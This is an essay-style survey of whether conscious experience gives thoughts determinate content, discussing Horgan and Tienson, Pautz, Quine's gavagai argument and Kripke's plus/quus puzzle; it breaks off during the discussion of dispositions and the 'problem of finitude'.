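# Does Only Conscious Experience Give Thoughts a Determinate Content?

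## The argument and the terms it uses

In the philosophy of mind, *intentionality* is the property of being about something. (This technical sense has no special connection with doing things on purpose.) Someone who looks across a field and thinks "there's a rabbit" has a thought about rabbits. The thought's *content* is what it represents, that there is a rabbit over there. Philosophers want to know why a thought has the content it has, since the event in the thinker's head is a pattern of firing neurons that is nothing like a rabbit.

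Since the late 1970s, most answers have appealed to relations between the thinker and the outside world. On a *tracking theory*, content comes from causal, informational or historical links between brain states and things in the world. Very roughly, a thought is about rabbits because rabbits set off thoughts of that type. Other answers appeal to the behaviour a thought leads to, or to its connections with other thoughts. A smaller group of philosophers, among them Terence Horgan, George Graham, John Tienson, Galen Strawson and David Pitt, think that all these facts together don't determine a thought's content, and that only conscious experience does.

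Experience here means *phenomenal character*, or what it is like for the subject to be in a mental state. Toothache, seeing red and the feeling of déjà vu all have it. For decades, the standard view was that phenomenal character has little to do with intentionality, which is the property of being about something. On this view, sensations feel like something but are not about anything, while beliefs are about things but not because of any way they feel. Horgan and Tienson (2002) named this view "separatism" and rejected both of its claims. Separatism was appealing partly because it separated the problem of intentionality, which looked manageable, from the problem of consciousness, which looked very hard to explain scientifically.

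These philosophers usually oppose separatism by claiming that thinking has a feel of its own. The rabbit-spotter sees a brown shape, perhaps hears the words "there's a rabbit" in inner speech, and perhaps feels a flicker of pleasure. These are all examples of *sensory phenomenology*, which includes perception, bodily feeling, emotion, imagery and inner speech. *Cognitive phenomenology* is a supposed further phenomenal character that belongs to the thinking itself. Horgan and Tienson illustrate it with the sentence "Time flies", which one can hear as a cliché or as an order to time the flies in an insect race. They think the experience differs between the two readings even though the sound is the same. Many philosophers deny that there is any phenomenology beyond the sensory kind.

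Three more terms classify contents by where they come from. Suppose two men look at two different barns and each says "That's an old barn." In one sense they say different things, because whether each man is right depends on the age of the barn he is looking at. This is *wide content*, which depends partly on the thinker's surroundings or history. In another sense they both say that there is a real barn in front of the speaker, not a papier-mâché one, and that it is old. This is *narrow content*, which depends only on the thinker's intrinsic state. The example comes from Horgan and Tienson, who hold that phenomenal character settles only narrow content and that the environment supplies the rest. *Derived content* is content that a thing has only through its relation to some other contentful state or to an interpreter. For example, the letters c-a-t stand for cats because people use them to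 express thoughts about cats.

The idea is older than the term "phenomenal intentionality". Uriah Kriegel, in *The Phenomenal Intentionality Research Program* (2013), suggests that when Franz Brentano revived the topic of intentionality in 1874, he and his students were discussing the conscious kind and probably recognised no other. Kriegel credits a 1987 paper by Brian Loar with the first explicit discussion in analytic philosophy. In the early 1990s, according to the reconstruction in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016), John Searle argued that only consciousness can settle how a thought represents its object, for example as Superman rather than as Clark Kent. The term itself was introduced in Horgan and Tienson's paper and in Loar's *Phenomenal Intentionality as the Basis of Mental Content* (2003). Loar imagined an isolated brain, physically identical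 to his own, whose thoughts point outward just as his do but don't refer to the same things. Pitt's book *The Quality of Thought* (2024) is the most uncompromising statement of the idea so far. Pitt remembers hearing Jerry Fodor, a leading advocate of the naturalistic approach, call any essential link between intentionality and experience "intellectual suicide".

### No fact, or only no evidence

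"Nothing settles what she is thinking" can mean that the available evidence leaves the answer open (*underdetermination*) or that there is no fact about what she is thinking (*indeterminacy*). The argument needs the second, stronger claim. If no record survives of Arthur Conan Doyle's blood group, the evidence underdetermines what it was, but he still had one. Doyle never gave Sherlock Holmes a blood group, so there is no fact about whether Holmes's was A or O.

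W. V. O. Quine pointed out that wherever there is a rabbit there are also undetached rabbit parts, so a listener cannot tell from a speaker's behaviour which the speaker has in mind. This limits the listener's evidence, but the speaker's thought could still be about one rather than the other. Pitt uses a stronger version of the point against tracking theories. Anything that is a rabbit is also, necessarily, a collection of undetached rabbit parts, so every causal link between a thought and a rabbit is also a link between the thought and that collection. If content consists only of causal links, there is "no fact of the matter" about which one the thought represents.

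The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates the case with a Martian who knows every physical fact about Earth and still cannot tell whether we think of rabbits or of rabbit parts. The Martian's failure shows that there is no answer only if a good enough reasoner could deduce any answer from a complete physical description. Many physicalists deny this about the mind in general. They hold that the physical facts determine the mental facts, even though nobody could deduce the mental facts from the physical ones by reasoning alone. On their view, the Martian, like Doyle's biographer, may be unable to discover an answer that exists.

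Before any theorising, one's thoughts seem to be about rabbits rather than rabbit parts, and about triangles rather than closed three-sided figures. Kriegel requires a "determinate" content to be this fine-grained. The standard is demanding because nothing could be a triangle without being a closed three-sided figure, and no creature could encounter one without encountering the other.

### The argument in steps

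Graham, Horgan and Tienson gave the argument briefly in several places, including their chapter *Consciousness and intentionality* (2007). The clearest statement comes from a critic, Adam Pautz, in *Does Phenomenology Ground Mental Content?* (2013). Slightly reworded, it runs:

1. In general, there are determinate facts about what we think and mean.
2. The physical facts do not fix those facts.
3. If the physical facts do not fix them, then there can be such facts only if cognitive phenomenology fixes them.
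4. So there can be determinate facts about what we think and mean only if cognitive phenomenology fixes them (from 2 and 3).
5. So cognitive phenomenology fixes what we think and mean (from 1 and 4).

Step 1 is the *determinacy premise*, step 2 the *insufficiency premise* and step 3 the *experience premise*. "Physical facts" here includes functional facts, which are facts about what causes a state and what the state causes. Write D for "there are determinate facts about what we think", P for "the physical facts fix them" and C for "cognitive phenomenology fixes them". The premises are D, not-P, and "if not-P, then (if D, then C)". The second and third premises imply "if D, then C", which together with the first implies C. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise.

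The determinacy premise fails if our thoughts are less definite than they seem. Quine accepted that they are. Pautz describes a milder position, on which simple perceptual beliefs have determinate contents while beliefs about electrons or arithmetic do not. Even this position leaves no need for cognitive phenomenology, because the beliefs it treats as determinate are those closest to the senses, and ordinary sensory experience can fix their contents. Horgan and Tienson defend the premise by appealing to introspection. They compare the thought that rabbits have tails with its counterpart about collections of rabbit parts, and call it "plainly false" that there is any indeterminacy between the two, because what it is like to think one differs from what it is like to think the other. But this is also their reason for believing that experience fixes the content of thoughts, so a reader who doubts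 the introspective report loses the support for both premises.

The insufficiency premise is false if even one account shows how the physical facts pick out rabbits, and how they pick out addition over the deviant functions in Saul Kripke's puzzle, which agree with addition on every sum anyone could ever compute. Pautz objects that the literature contains many candidates, and that Graham, Horgan and Tienson neither go through them nor give a reason in principle why they must all fail. He makes this objection even though he thinks that tracking theories are in "a state of stagnation". Kriegel reports that Horgan and Graham later tried to rule out the plausible candidates in turn. But even refuting all of those would not establish the premise, which covers all the physical facts taken together, including combinations that nobody has yet built a theory from.

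The experience premise claims both that nothing non-physical except cognitive phenomenology could fix content and that cognitive phenomenology could. Pautz gives two counterexamples to the first claim. One is Brentano's thesis that intentionality is basic. On this view, there is no further explanation of why a thought is about rabbits, and the thought need not involve any feel. The other is Pautz's own view that sensory experience is about things such as shapes and colours in a way that physical facts alone do not explain, and that this sensory content, together with the functional facts, is enough for all the determinacy our thoughts have. To rule out Pautz's view, Graham, Horgan and Tienson would have to show that people physically and sensorily identical to us, but without the extra feel of thinking, would have much less determinate thoughts.

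The founding papers offer little support for the claim that a feel could fix a content at all. Strawson, whom Pautz quotes, asks how cognitive experience can deliver determinateness and answers, "It just can." Horgan and Graham, writing in 2010, called a detailed account "an agenda item for the future". Ben White sides with them in *Attention, Gestalt Principles, and the Determinacy of Perceptual Content*, but still describes such claims as "largely programmatic". White's own attempt to do better concerns perception, where the connection between feel and content is easiest to believe in. Bailey and Richards (2013), in *Horgan and Tienson on phenomenology and intentionality*, doubt that phenomenal character determines any content beyond perception. None of this proves the premise false, but the case for it rests mostly on the apparent lack of any other way to fix content, and Pautz has named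 two.

### Three strengths of the theory

The argument is one route to a more general position, the *phenomenal intentionality theory*. The Stanford Encyclopedia, in its revision of May 2026, separates three forms:

- **Weak:** some intentional states have their content purely in virtue of phenomenal character. Charles Siewert and David Chalmers have defended this, and so, in effect, does anyone who thinks that a visual experience is by its nature both a feeling and a representation.
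- **Moderate:** every intentional state either has its content in that way or gets it at least partly from states that do. Loar, Searle, Horgan, Tienson, Graham, Kriegel, Pautz and Michelle Montague belong here or close by.
- **Strong:** every intentional state has its content purely in virtue of phenomenal character. Pitt, Katalin Farkas and Angela Mendelovici have defended versions of this. Few others have.

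Most people, like the encyclopedia, mean the moderate form when they speak of the theory. The strong form has trouble with standing beliefs. Most people believe that grass is green even while they are asleep or thinking about lunch, and there is nothing it is like to believe it then. Pitt and Mendelovici reply that a standing belief does not, strictly speaking, have content. Moderates say that its content is derived, but disagree about how. Searle holds that the belief is a disposition to have conscious thoughts. Horgan and Tienson hold that it gets its content from its functional relations to conscious states, and Kriegel holds that it gets its content from what an ideally rational interpreter would ascribe to the believer.

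The moderate form is a claim only about actual intentional states, so a defender could allow that some merely possible creature has thoughts that don't depend on consciousness. It also doesn't require cognitive phenomenology. Loar and Pautz both locate the source of content in sensory experience, so Pautz can reject the argument's conclusion and still hold a theory of this kind.

The argument does not establish the moderate form by itself either. If it is sound, some thoughts get their content from how they feel, which is the weak form. Kriegel sets out the extra step it needs: only phenomenal intentionality is determinate without deriving its determinacy from something else, and basic intentionality must be determinate in that way, so only phenomenal intentionality is basic. A philosopher who thinks that frogs or thermostats have crude, indeterminate but genuine intentionality will reject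 the second premise.

### Where physicalism comes in

*Physicalism* is the view that everything, including the mind, is physical or depends wholly on what is physical. Philosophers often make this precise using *supervenience*. A supervenes on B when there can be no difference in A without a difference in B. If physicalism is true, the mental supervenes on the physical, so a perfect physical copy of our world would contain the same experiences and thoughts.

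The phenomenal intentionality theory is consistent with that. Consciousness might turn out to be a brain process, or even a kind of tracking, in which case content would come from consciousness and consciousness from matter. Adding the insufficiency premise creates a conflict. If the physical facts fix what our experiences are like, and what our experiences are like fixes what we think, then the physical facts fix what we think, which the insufficiency premise denies. Anyone who accepts the whole argument must therefore say that the physical facts do not fix experience, which is dualism or close to it. In a passage that Pautz quotes, Graham, Horgan and Tienson allow that their position might be "tantamount to dualism".

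One way to soften the result is to stay agnostic about how experience relates to the brain, as Pitt recommends. Pitt can do so because the rabbit case, as Pitt uses it, counts only against causal and informational theories. The brain's intrinsic nature might still fix how a thought feels, and so its content. Pautz thinks that idea has absurd consequences. If some neural property by itself amounted to believing that two plus two equals four, then a patch of tissue with that property would give its owner that belief even if the tissue were cut off from every ability to count.

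"Fix" in the insufficiency premise could also be read as "explain". Physical facts would then guarantee our thoughts by brute necessity, and nothing would explain why one brain state goes with thoughts about rabbits and another with thoughts about rabbit parts. Pautz calls this view "primitivist physicalism" and observes that it posits the same things as dualism, differing only in its claim that a physical copy of us without our experiences is impossible. Pautz objects that the view is uneconomical because it needs many unexplained principles linking brain states to contents, but admits that this objection is not decisive.

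A committed physicalist who thinks that our thoughts are determinate will reverse the argument and conclude that the physical facts must settle whether a thought is about rabbits, even if no one has found out how. Horgan and Tienson instead hold that the physical facts don't settle this, and they accept that Chalmers's "hard problem" becomes larger as a result. That problem is to explain why a given brain process feels the way it does, or like anything at all. On their view, it also includes explaining why the process is directed at rabbits.

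## Rabbits and undetached rabbit parts

The most famous argument that reference is indeterminate comes from *Translation and Meaning*, the second chapter of Quine's *Word and Object* (1960). Quine imagines a linguist learning the language of a people no outsider has met, without an interpreter or a related language to help. He calls this *radical translation*. The linguist can observe only what a speaker says and does and what is happening around them.

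### What the linguist can find out

A rabbit runs past, the speaker says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "Rabbit" as a first guess. Listening for more remarks won't test the guess very well. Suppose the language has one-word sentences that mean "Animal", "White" and "Rabbit". Someone who sees a white rabbit will utter only one of them at a time, so the linguist can't tell from unprompted remarks that the other two would also have been acceptable. The linguist has to ask "Gavagai?" in many different situations and note whether the speaker agrees, disagrees or does neither. The linguist also has to work out which words signal agreement. If the usual answers are "Evet" and "Yok", Quine suggests repeating the speaker's own remarks back and taking whichever answer comes up more often as the probable "yes".

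Quine sums up this kind of evidence in the notion of *stimulus meaning*. A stimulation is a pattern of light reaching the eyes over a short period, together with whatever reaches the other senses. Quine uses stimulations instead of rabbits because a good enough fake rabbit would get the same answer. A stimulation belongs to the *affirmative* stimulus meaning of a sentence if the speaker would reject the sentence after some other stimulation and then accept it after this one. The *negative* stimulus meaning is the same with acceptance and rejection swapped, and the stimulus meaning is the ordered pair of the two.

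This definition concerns what the speaker *would* say, so it covers stimulations that no linguist will ever arrange. Quine's argument therefore doesn't depend on the linguist having limited time or too few observations.

Suppose "Gavagai" has the same stimulus meaning as the English sentence "Rabbit". Quine accepts translating one sentence as the other, but it doesn't follow that the *word* "gavagai" applies to rabbits. Whenever a rabbit is in view, so are an undetached rabbit part and a *rabbit stage*, a brief slice of a rabbit's life. If "gavagai" were a word for parts or stages, the same stimulations would prompt the same answers. Quine adds two stranger candidates, the single scattered object made up of all the world's rabbits and the abstract property of rabbithood. Pointing doesn't settle which is meant, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a part of it and a stage of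 it.

### Translating "the same as"

The linguist could touch a rabbit's ear, then its foot, and ask, "Is this the same gavagai as that?" A yes would seem to show that the speaker isn't talking about parts, since an ear is not a foot. But to ask the question in the speaker's language, the linguist must first decide which expression means "is the same as".

Suppose the linguist is also trying to translate the expression "blik", and consider three translation manuals. Manual A translates "gavagai" as "rabbit" and "blik" as "is the same as". Manual B translates "gavagai" as "undetached rabbit part" and "blik" as "is part of the same animal as". Manual C translates them as "rabbit stage" and "is a stage of the same animal as". The linguist points twice and asks whether this gavagai blik that one.

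| What the linguist points to | Speaker's answer | Manual A | Manual B | Manual C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ear, then the foot, of one rabbit | Yes | Same rabbit: true | Parts of one animal: true | Stages of one animal: true |
| The ears of two different rabbits | No | Same rabbit: false | Parts of one animal: false | Stages of one animal: false |
| One rabbit at noon and again at one o'clock | Yes | Same rabbit: true | Parts of one animal: true | Stages of one animal: true |

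All three manuals fit all the answers. A manual that translated "gavagai" as "undetached rabbit part" but kept "is the same as" for "blik" would not fit the first row. So the identity question rules out some combinations of translations, but no translation of "gavagai" by itself.

The trick extends to the rest of the language. Richard (1997) applies it to German. On this interpretation, the word for "cat" applies to undetached cat parts, and the word for "runs" applies to undetached parts of things that run. The German for "A cat is running" is then true if and only if some undetached cat part is an undetached part of something running, which happens exactly when a cat is running.

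Quine concludes that translation is indeterminate. Rival manuals can fit everything a speaker is disposed to say and still conflict, and no fact makes one of them correct. The version of this thesis about what words refer to is called the *inscrutability of reference*.

Even if no evidence could decide between rival translations, it takes a further premise to conclude that there is no fact about which is correct. According to Hossein Khani's *Quine and First-Person Authority*, Noam Chomsky objected that translation is no worse off than physics, where theories also go beyond the evidence. Quine replied that Chomsky had missed the point, because translation remains open even after we settle on a theory of nature and fix all the physical facts within it. Quine's premise is that linguistic meaning contains nothing beyond what people could gather from overt behaviour in observable circumstances.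 If that is right, and behaviour doesn't settle which translation is correct, nothing else could.

The larger argument's insufficiency premise covers all the physical facts, including those about the brain, but Quine's linguist deliberately ignores the brain. In *Word and Object*, Quine writes that looking deep into the speaker's head would be "inappropriate even if feasible", because he is interested in the usage that speakers share. Someone who thinks that neural wiring settles whether a person means rabbits could therefore agree with every entry in the table. The case still raises a difficulty for causal theories, as Pitt's version of it showed.

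### White rabbits and rabbits' ears

Gareth Evans, in "Identity and Predication" (1975), argued that the rivals break down once "gavagai" combines with other words. Imagine a brown rabbit with one white foot. Speakers refuse to call it a "white gavagai", using their word for "white". If "gavagai" applies to undetached rabbit parts, what does "white" apply to? Williams (2007), in *Gavagai again*, sets out the three answers that Evans considered:

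- **White things.** The foot is white and is an undetached rabbit part, so speakers should have said yes.
- **Parts of white rabbits.** This gives the right answer for the rabbit, but "white house" now goes wrong, because no part of a house is part of a white rabbit.
- **Parts of any white thing.** Houses are fine again. But the foot is itself a white thing, so each of its toes is both a part of a white thing and a rabbit part, and speakers should again have said yes.

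Jerry Fodor later added a simpler case. Speakers never accept that something is both a rabbit and an ear. But if "rabbit" applied to undetached rabbit parts and "ear" to undetached ear parts, both words would apply to the tip of a rabbit's ear.

Evans used tense to argue against reading "rabbit" as "rabbit stage". If "was running" applies to a stage when an earlier stage of the same animal was running, then "a rabbit was running" is false when the rabbit died in mid-run, because there is no later stage. Richard answers that the sentence has two readings, like "The president was a Republican", which can be about the current president's past or about a past president. On the reading Evans needs, the sentence means that at some earlier time there was a rabbit stage that was running, which a stage theorist can also say.

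Evans conceded that he had only shown that some plausible proposals fail, and Williams set out to build better ones. For stages, much of the work already existed. Some metaphysicians, including Theodore Sider and Katherine Hawley, think that ordinary objects really are momentary stages, so they have had to explain how everyday talk about objects can be true. On their account, "Mopsy was running" is true if Mopsy's present stage has a suitable earlier *counterpart*, here an earlier stage of the same rabbit, that was running. Counting looks harder, since a hutch that held one rabbit all Tuesday held infinitely many rabbit stages. But the Quinean can count stages as "the same" when they are counterparts, as Manual C does, and then there is one rabbit in the hutch.

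Williams treats parts in a similar way. A tiny part of a rabbit has its neighbours as counterparts, and "white" applies to the part if it and its counterparts together have a white outer surface. He gets Evans's sentences right by letting the topic of conversation determine which parts are counterparts. When people are discussing rabbits, a part's counterparts are all the parts of the same rabbit, so no part of the brown rabbit is white. When people are discussing feet, its counterparts are only the parts of the same foot, so the toe is white.

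Fodor's case is harder. "Something is both a rabbit and an ear" comes out false only if the relevant counterparts stay the same throughout the sentence, and Williams can't find a principled reason why they should. Someone tugging the white ear of a mostly black rabbit might say, "This is a white ear, but it is also a mostly black rabbit." We would take that as a pun, but someone who interprets English in terms of parts may have to accept it as literally true.

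The replies from Evans and Fodor are a serious problem for undetached rabbit parts, but much less of one for rabbit stages. The closest thing to a problem sentence for the stage theory is "Something is both a statue and a lump of clay", which sounds fine. Reference is inscrutable if even one rival interpretation survives. However, Williams covers only a fragment of English, and even there the stage theory needs an addition to handle "John read *War and Peace* yesterday", which is about a stretch of time rather than any instant in it.

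Evans also argued more generally that a theory of what someone's words mean ought to be simple, and that words should therefore apply to things whose boundaries the speakers are sensitive to. The rabbit interpretation is simpler because it doesn't need the extra counterpart relations. Whether simplicity or naturalness can make an interpretation correct, rather than just convenient, matters even more for interpretations that permute reference across the whole language, so that "cat" refers to cherries.

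### "I know which I mean"

Quine thought his conclusion applied to English speakers too. One can translate English into the foreign language with Manual A and back into English with Manual B, which turns "rabbit" into "undetached rabbit part". If neither manual is wrong, this perverse translation of English into English isn't wrong either.

John Searle found this absurd. His *Indeterminacy, Empiricism, and the First Person* (1987) starts from what he takes to be Quine's behaviourist assumptions. On these assumptions, the objective reality of meaning is just a disposition to make certain sounds in response to certain stimulations of the nerve endings, with no thoughts or consciousness in between. Searle agrees that the assumptions lead to indeterminacy. But he objects that they also imply, in words that Hossein Khani quotes, that "there isn't any difference for me between meaning rabbit or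 rabbit stage". Searle thinks we know from our own case that there is such a difference, so behaviourism must be false. Gregory's *Indeterminacy and the Data of Introspection* describes the argument as a *reductio ad absurdum* of linguistic behaviourism.

Quine and Searle agree that if behaviourism is true, there is no fact about whether I mean rabbits or undetached rabbit parts. Quine accepts behaviourism and concludes that there is no such fact, while Searle holds that there is one and concludes that behaviourism is false. Simon Blackburn made much the same objection as Searle in 1984, allowing that indeterminacy might trouble a "bleak physicalistic outsider" but denying that it troubles the speaker. Even if Searle is right, his argument shows only that meaning involves more than dispositions to behave. It could also involve something about the brain that is neither behaviour nor experience,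 so it takes another argument to show that meaning depends on phenomenal character.

Quine's own answer is that in practice we stop asking what our words refer to by "acquiescing in our mother tongue and taking its words at face value". *Quine's Indeterminacy* (George 2014) explains this using an imagined neighbour, Smith, who speaks English just as Quine does. Quine holds that one can correctly interpret Smith's "rabbit" in several ways, but insists that his own "rabbit" refers to rabbits. This seems inconsistent, since Smith could say the same about Quine.

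On George's reading, there is no inconsistency, because Quine takes a claim about what Smith refers to as a claim about how to pair Smith's words with one's own, not about a hidden relation between Smith's words and the world. Many pairings work, so Smith's reference is indeterminate. By contrast, "My word 'rabbit' refers to rabbits" is as trivial as saying that "Rabbits are herbivores" is true if and only if rabbits are herbivores, and accepting it is part of being fluent in English. If Quine adopted a new home language, he could find rival translations of his old word "rabbit", but he would in effect be talking about someone else's words, and his new words would seem just as unproblematic.

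This lets Quine agree with every sentence Searle might utter, including "'Rabbit' refers to rabbits" and "'Rabbit' does not refer to undetached rabbit parts." But speakers would accept those sentences under any of the rival interpretations, provided the interpreter also adjusts the meaning of "refers to". So their acceptance doesn't show that one interpretation is right. Searle will answer that he knows not only which sentences to accept but also which of the two things he has in mind, and that Quine's account leaves out the latter. The case of the duplicate who shares this conviction bears on whether it is evidence of anything.

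Quine's defenders disagree about what he should say here. Peter Hylton argues that no issue of indeterminacy arises while we are simply using our language. Hossein Khani replies that this overlooks the words "in practice", because our reasons for no longer asking what our own words refer to are practical. If we stopped asking because our own meanings were determinate, the foreign speaker's would be determinate too, and the linguist would merely lack evidence. Quine's writings give some support to both. He wrote that radical translation "begins at home", but also, in a passage George quotes, that inscrutability "emerges only in translation".

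Hossein Khani's own suggestion draws on P. F. Strawson. Part of learning to use the phrase "means that" is learning to apply it to other people by observing them and to oneself without observation, and members of a language community treat what people say about their own meaning as reliable by default. Donald Davidson thought this restates the problem, since it is odd to trust claims made without evidence more than claims made with it. Hossein Khani answers that using the phrase in both ways is just part of mastering the language. This may well explain why nobody asks me to prove that I mean rabbits, but the suggestion is deliberately neutral on whether there is a fact about what I mean, which was Searle's question.

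George thinks that critics who attack Quine's behaviourism concede too much, because they grant that Quine has told us what the behavioural evidence is. Quine says it consists of assent and dissent. He can't say that assent is inner agreement, since he wants it to be publicly observable. At one point he suggests identifying it with activity in the muscles, including those used in speech, but nobody normally observes that either.

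### Does the difference in feel do the fixing?

Graham, Horgan and Tienson (2007) agree with Searle and add that the difference in what it is like to have the two thoughts determines which one a person is having. Horgan and Graham, whom Pautz quotes, similarly say that there is a determinate fact about what you are thinking, and that you know it, because there is something it is like to think it. White lists their *Phenomenal Intentionality and Content Determinacy* (2012) among works that rely on a special non-sensory phenomenology here.

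One could accept that the two thoughts feel different but attribute the difference to inner speech, since "Rabbits have tails" and "Collections of undetached rabbit parts have tail-subsets" are different strings of words and sound different in one's head. Horgan and Tienson (2002) reply that many conscious thoughts involve no words. Someone deep in conversation while working in a garage may reach for a tool in a cabinet, thinking that it is there without saying so even inwardly. They also reply that even when we think in words, we experience the words as meaning something, as their "Time flies" example showed earlier.

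These replies make it plausible that there is more to the experience of thinking than the sound of words. They give less support to the claim that thinking of a rabbit feels different from thinking of undetached rabbit parts. To test that claim without inner speech, one would have to think wordlessly of a rabbit, then wordlessly of a collection of undetached rabbit parts, and compare the two. It isn't obvious that anybody can have the second thought without words. Similarly, the thought about the tool in the cabinet may well have a feel, but the example gives no reason to think that it would feel different if it were about undetached tool parts.

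Suppose the difference is real and is not due to the words. There are then three claims to keep apart:

1. In me, this thought about rabbits feels different from this thought about rabbit parts.
2. Necessarily, any two thoughts that feel exactly alike have the same content, whoever has them.
3. A thought has its content *because* of how it feels.

Introspection supports at most the first claim. The second says that content supervenes on phenomenal character, and comparing two of one person's thoughts can't establish it. Even if a person's thoughts about rabbits feel different from their thoughts about rabbit parts, someone else's thoughts about rabbit parts could feel the way the first person's thoughts about rabbits do. (The case of shapes with very many sides includes a version of this swap.) Horgan and Graham's explanation needs the third claim, which is stronger than the second because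 feel and content could vary together even if the feel were only an effect of the content, or if both depended on something in the brain. Bailey and Richards make a version of this objection. They argue that phenomenology could determine content only if phenomenal and intentional states varied together in a particular way, and that Horgan, Tienson and Graham's arguments don't show that they do.

Horgan and Tienson argue for the second claim with an example from vision. They consider any possible creature whose experiences are exactly like yours throughout its life. If you seem to see a picture hanging crooked, so does your duplicate, and in both cases the experience is accurate only if there is a crooked picture there. But they understand accuracy in terms of how the environment must be, and an environment that contains a crooked picture also contains undetached picture parts in a crooked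 arrangement, and vice versa. So even if the two creatures share all their conditions of accuracy, those conditions don't distinguish seeing a picture from seeing undetached picture parts. The argument may show that experience fixes *some* content, but that content is too coarse to answer Quine.

### Seeing a whole rabbit

On White's account of perception, when we look at a rabbit, the visual system first organises the scene into separate objects, and attention then selects one of them.

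The organising follows *Gestalt principles*. People tend to see things as belonging together when they are close together, look similar, lie along a smooth line or within a closed outline, or move together. According to White, we see a rabbit as one bounded whole rather than an assembly of parts because it has a continuous outline and fairly uniform fur. Its front and back halves also move off together, so we see one thing that lasts through time rather than a succession of stages.

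Attention then makes one of the candidates stand out. White compares this to the drawing that looks like a duck or a rabbit depending on how one attends to it. Researchers disagree about what attention does to experience. In an experiment by Marisa Carrasco and colleagues (2004), a brief cue drew people's attention to one of two striped patches, and people then reported the tilt of whichever patch had the higher contrast. They tended to choose the patch they were attending to, as if attention had raised its apparent contrast. Jacob Beck and Keith Schneider (2017) think this was a bias in how people respond when forced to choose, because the effect disappears when people judge only whether the two patches match. On their view, attention just makes a patch more salient. White argues that attention can single out a candidate on either view. If attention changes how things look, it changes which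 properties we see them as having, and if it only makes something salient, it can still settle which thing the experience is about.

There is also some evidence that grouping comes before selection. People sometimes combine features wrongly, for example by seeing the colour of one item on another. William Prinzmetal (1995) found that these errors are more common within a perceptual group than between groups. We would expect this if grouping marks out the objects that attention can then select.

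None of this requires experience to fix the content of a perception. Grouping and attention are also ways of processing information, and that processing could determine what a perception represents while producing a certain feel as a by-product. White recognizes this problem and gives two replies. The first is that we would have far less reason to think that grouping affects content if it didn't change how things look. The standard example is the Kanizsa figure, three black discs with wedges missing, in which people see a bright white triangle that isn't there. But this reply concerns how we discover what a perception represents. A thermometer reading may be our main reason to think that a patient has a fever, but it doesn't cause or constitute the fever.

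White's other reply concerns *blindsight*, in which people with damage to the visual brain report seeing nothing in part of their visual field but can guess well above chance whether a line there is vertical or horizontal. Something in them seems to represent the line without any experience of it. White says that such unconscious states have determinate content only because of the conscious perceptions that states of the same kind normally help to produce. When we say that a blindsighted person's brain represents a horizontal line rather than a collection of undetached line parts, we are relying on what an ordinary viewer would consciously see. White denies that these states have determinate content of their own, on the grounds that causal and biological theories can't explain why a state represents a line rather than undetached line parts. This is a version of the insufficiency premise,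 at least as applied to existing theories, so the reply may persuade someone who already accepts that premise but doesn't separately support the view that experience fixes content. White allows that empirical data are unlikely to settle the matter.

A Quinean can also reinterpret White's explanation. The principles explain why the ear and the foot look as if they belong together. But undetached rabbit parts do belong together, since each is attached to the rest of the rabbit, and Manual B already had a phrase for this ("is part of the same animal as"). So the Quinean could say that we see undetached parts of one bounded, moving animal. White replies that reinterpretations like this seem possible only because Quine leaves first-person evidence about experience out of the data. Searle also relied on the first-person point of view.

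Physicalists can use White's psychology too. Evans thought that words should apply to things whose boundaries speakers are sensitive to, and grouping is a well-studied form of that sensitivity. If grouping helps to explain why we see and talk about rabbits and not their parts, it may do so whether or not it feels like anything. White's proposal also doesn't help defenders of cognitive phenomenology, which White distrusts. White suggests that thoughts get at least part of their determinacy from perception, because having certain concepts requires being disposed to apply them to what one perceives. That might work for thoughts about rabbits, but it is harder to see how it would work for thoughts about numbers.

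## Adding numbers never added before: plus and quus

Looking at rabbits may help give our thoughts about rabbits their content, but nobody can look at addition. Addition also covers infinitely many pairs of numbers, and a person only ever adds finitely many of them. Saul Kripke built a sceptical argument on this fact in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*, Kripke offered it as Wittgenstein's argument "as it struck Kripke", and expected that Wittgenstein would not have approved of all the wording.

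### Kripke's sceptic

Suppose you have only ever added numbers smaller than 57. Someone asks you to add 68 and 57, and you answer 125. A sceptic tells you that you should have said 5. Even Verheggen, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, calls this sceptic "bizarre".

The sceptic agrees that 125 is the sum of 68 and 57. The suggestion is that you never used "plus" or "+" for addition. You used them for a different function, *quus*, which Kripke writes as ⊕:

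x ⊕ y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x ⊕ y = 5, otherwise

| Question | Answer if you meant plus | Answer if you meant quus |
|---|---|---|
| 12 and 10 | 22 | 22 |
| 56 and 56 | 112 | 112 |
| 56 and 57 | 113 | 5 |
| 68 and 57 | 125 | 5 |

Plus and quus agree on every sum you have done so far, as they do in the top two rows. If you meant quus all along, you must now answer 5 to keep using "+" in the same way.

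The sceptic agrees that the suggestion is obviously false, but asks which fact about you makes it false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates two demands on this fact. It must make it true that you meant plus and not quus (the *constitution demand*), and it must determine which answers are correct, in new cases as well as old ones (the *normativity demand*). A fact that only predicts what you will say doesn't meet the second demand, because people sometimes give wrong answers.

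The sceptic grants that you perfectly remember everything you have done and thought, and that you never make mistakes in arithmetic. The problem also extends to the present, since if no fact settled what you meant yesterday, none settles what you mean today. The sceptic asks about the past only because a conversation needs some words whose present meaning nobody is questioning.

Searle could reply that Quine had left out the speaker's own point of view, because Quine's linguist could use only observable behaviour. That reply doesn't work against Kripke's sceptic, who sets "no behaviorist limitations" on the facts you may cite and allows facts about your brain, your feelings and your private thoughts.

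Kripke's Wittgenstein concludes that no fact meets both demands, then tries to explain how we can still talk about meaning. On his account, we may say that a person means plus if enough of their answers agree with ours. This condition covers when the statement is acceptable but doesn't supply a fact that makes it true, so it doesn't help anyone who accepts the determinacy premise and wants to know what the determinacy consists in.

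### Answers, habits and rules

Your past answers can't be the fact that determines which function you meant, since they fit both plus and quus. Kripke writes, in a passage quoted in Sider's *Kripke on Wittgenstein*, that "I gave myself only a finite number of examples", and any finite list of answers fits infinitely many functions.

A better candidate is what you were *disposed* to say. If someone had asked you for 68 + 57 yesterday, you would have said 125. This rules out quus as Kripke defines it, but the sceptic can pick another function. Let N be a number with so many digits that nobody could read it out in a lifetime, and let quus-N give the sum when both numbers are below N and 5 otherwise. You could not live long enough to hear a question that included such a large number, so you have no disposition to give one answer to it rather than another. Your dispositions therefore fit quus-N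 exactly as well as plus. Pautz, who uses functions of this kind, calls this the "problem of finitude" and regards it as the main difficulty for physicalists.

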